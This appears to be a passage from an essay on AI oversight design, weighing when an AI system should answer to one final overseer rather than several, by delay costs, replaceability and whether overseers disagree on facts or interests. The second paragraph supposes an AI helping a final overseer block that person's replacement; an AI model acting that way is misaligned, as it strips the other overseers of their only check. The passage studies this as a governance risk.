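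### What the dispute depends on

People who fully agree about voting theory can still disagree about whether to have a final overseer, because the choice depends mainly on three questions of fact. One is how much harm a delay does compared with a wrong order. If a fault spreads in seconds, an AI that waits for a vote may do worse than one that obeys a fallible person. When the overseers are setting the AI's goals for the next year, a week of argument does little harm, but a mistake could do a great deal.

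The dispute also depends on whether the other overseers can replace the final one. A chief executive whom a board can dismiss is much less dangerous than one who controls the AI and, through it, the board. The case for a single final overseer is strongest when the others can replace that person without his or her consent, but too slowly to cause daily reversals. If the AI would help the final overseer block a replacement, the others lose their only check on that person.

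It also matters whether the overseers disagree about facts or about interests. If they disagree about facts, having several overseers with different information is worth the trouble, and Critch and Russell's work on shifting priorities shows how evidence could settle some of the overseers' disputes. More evidence won't help if their interests conflict, and someone has to lose. A final overseer then makes the decision quicker and clearer, but no fairer to the losers.
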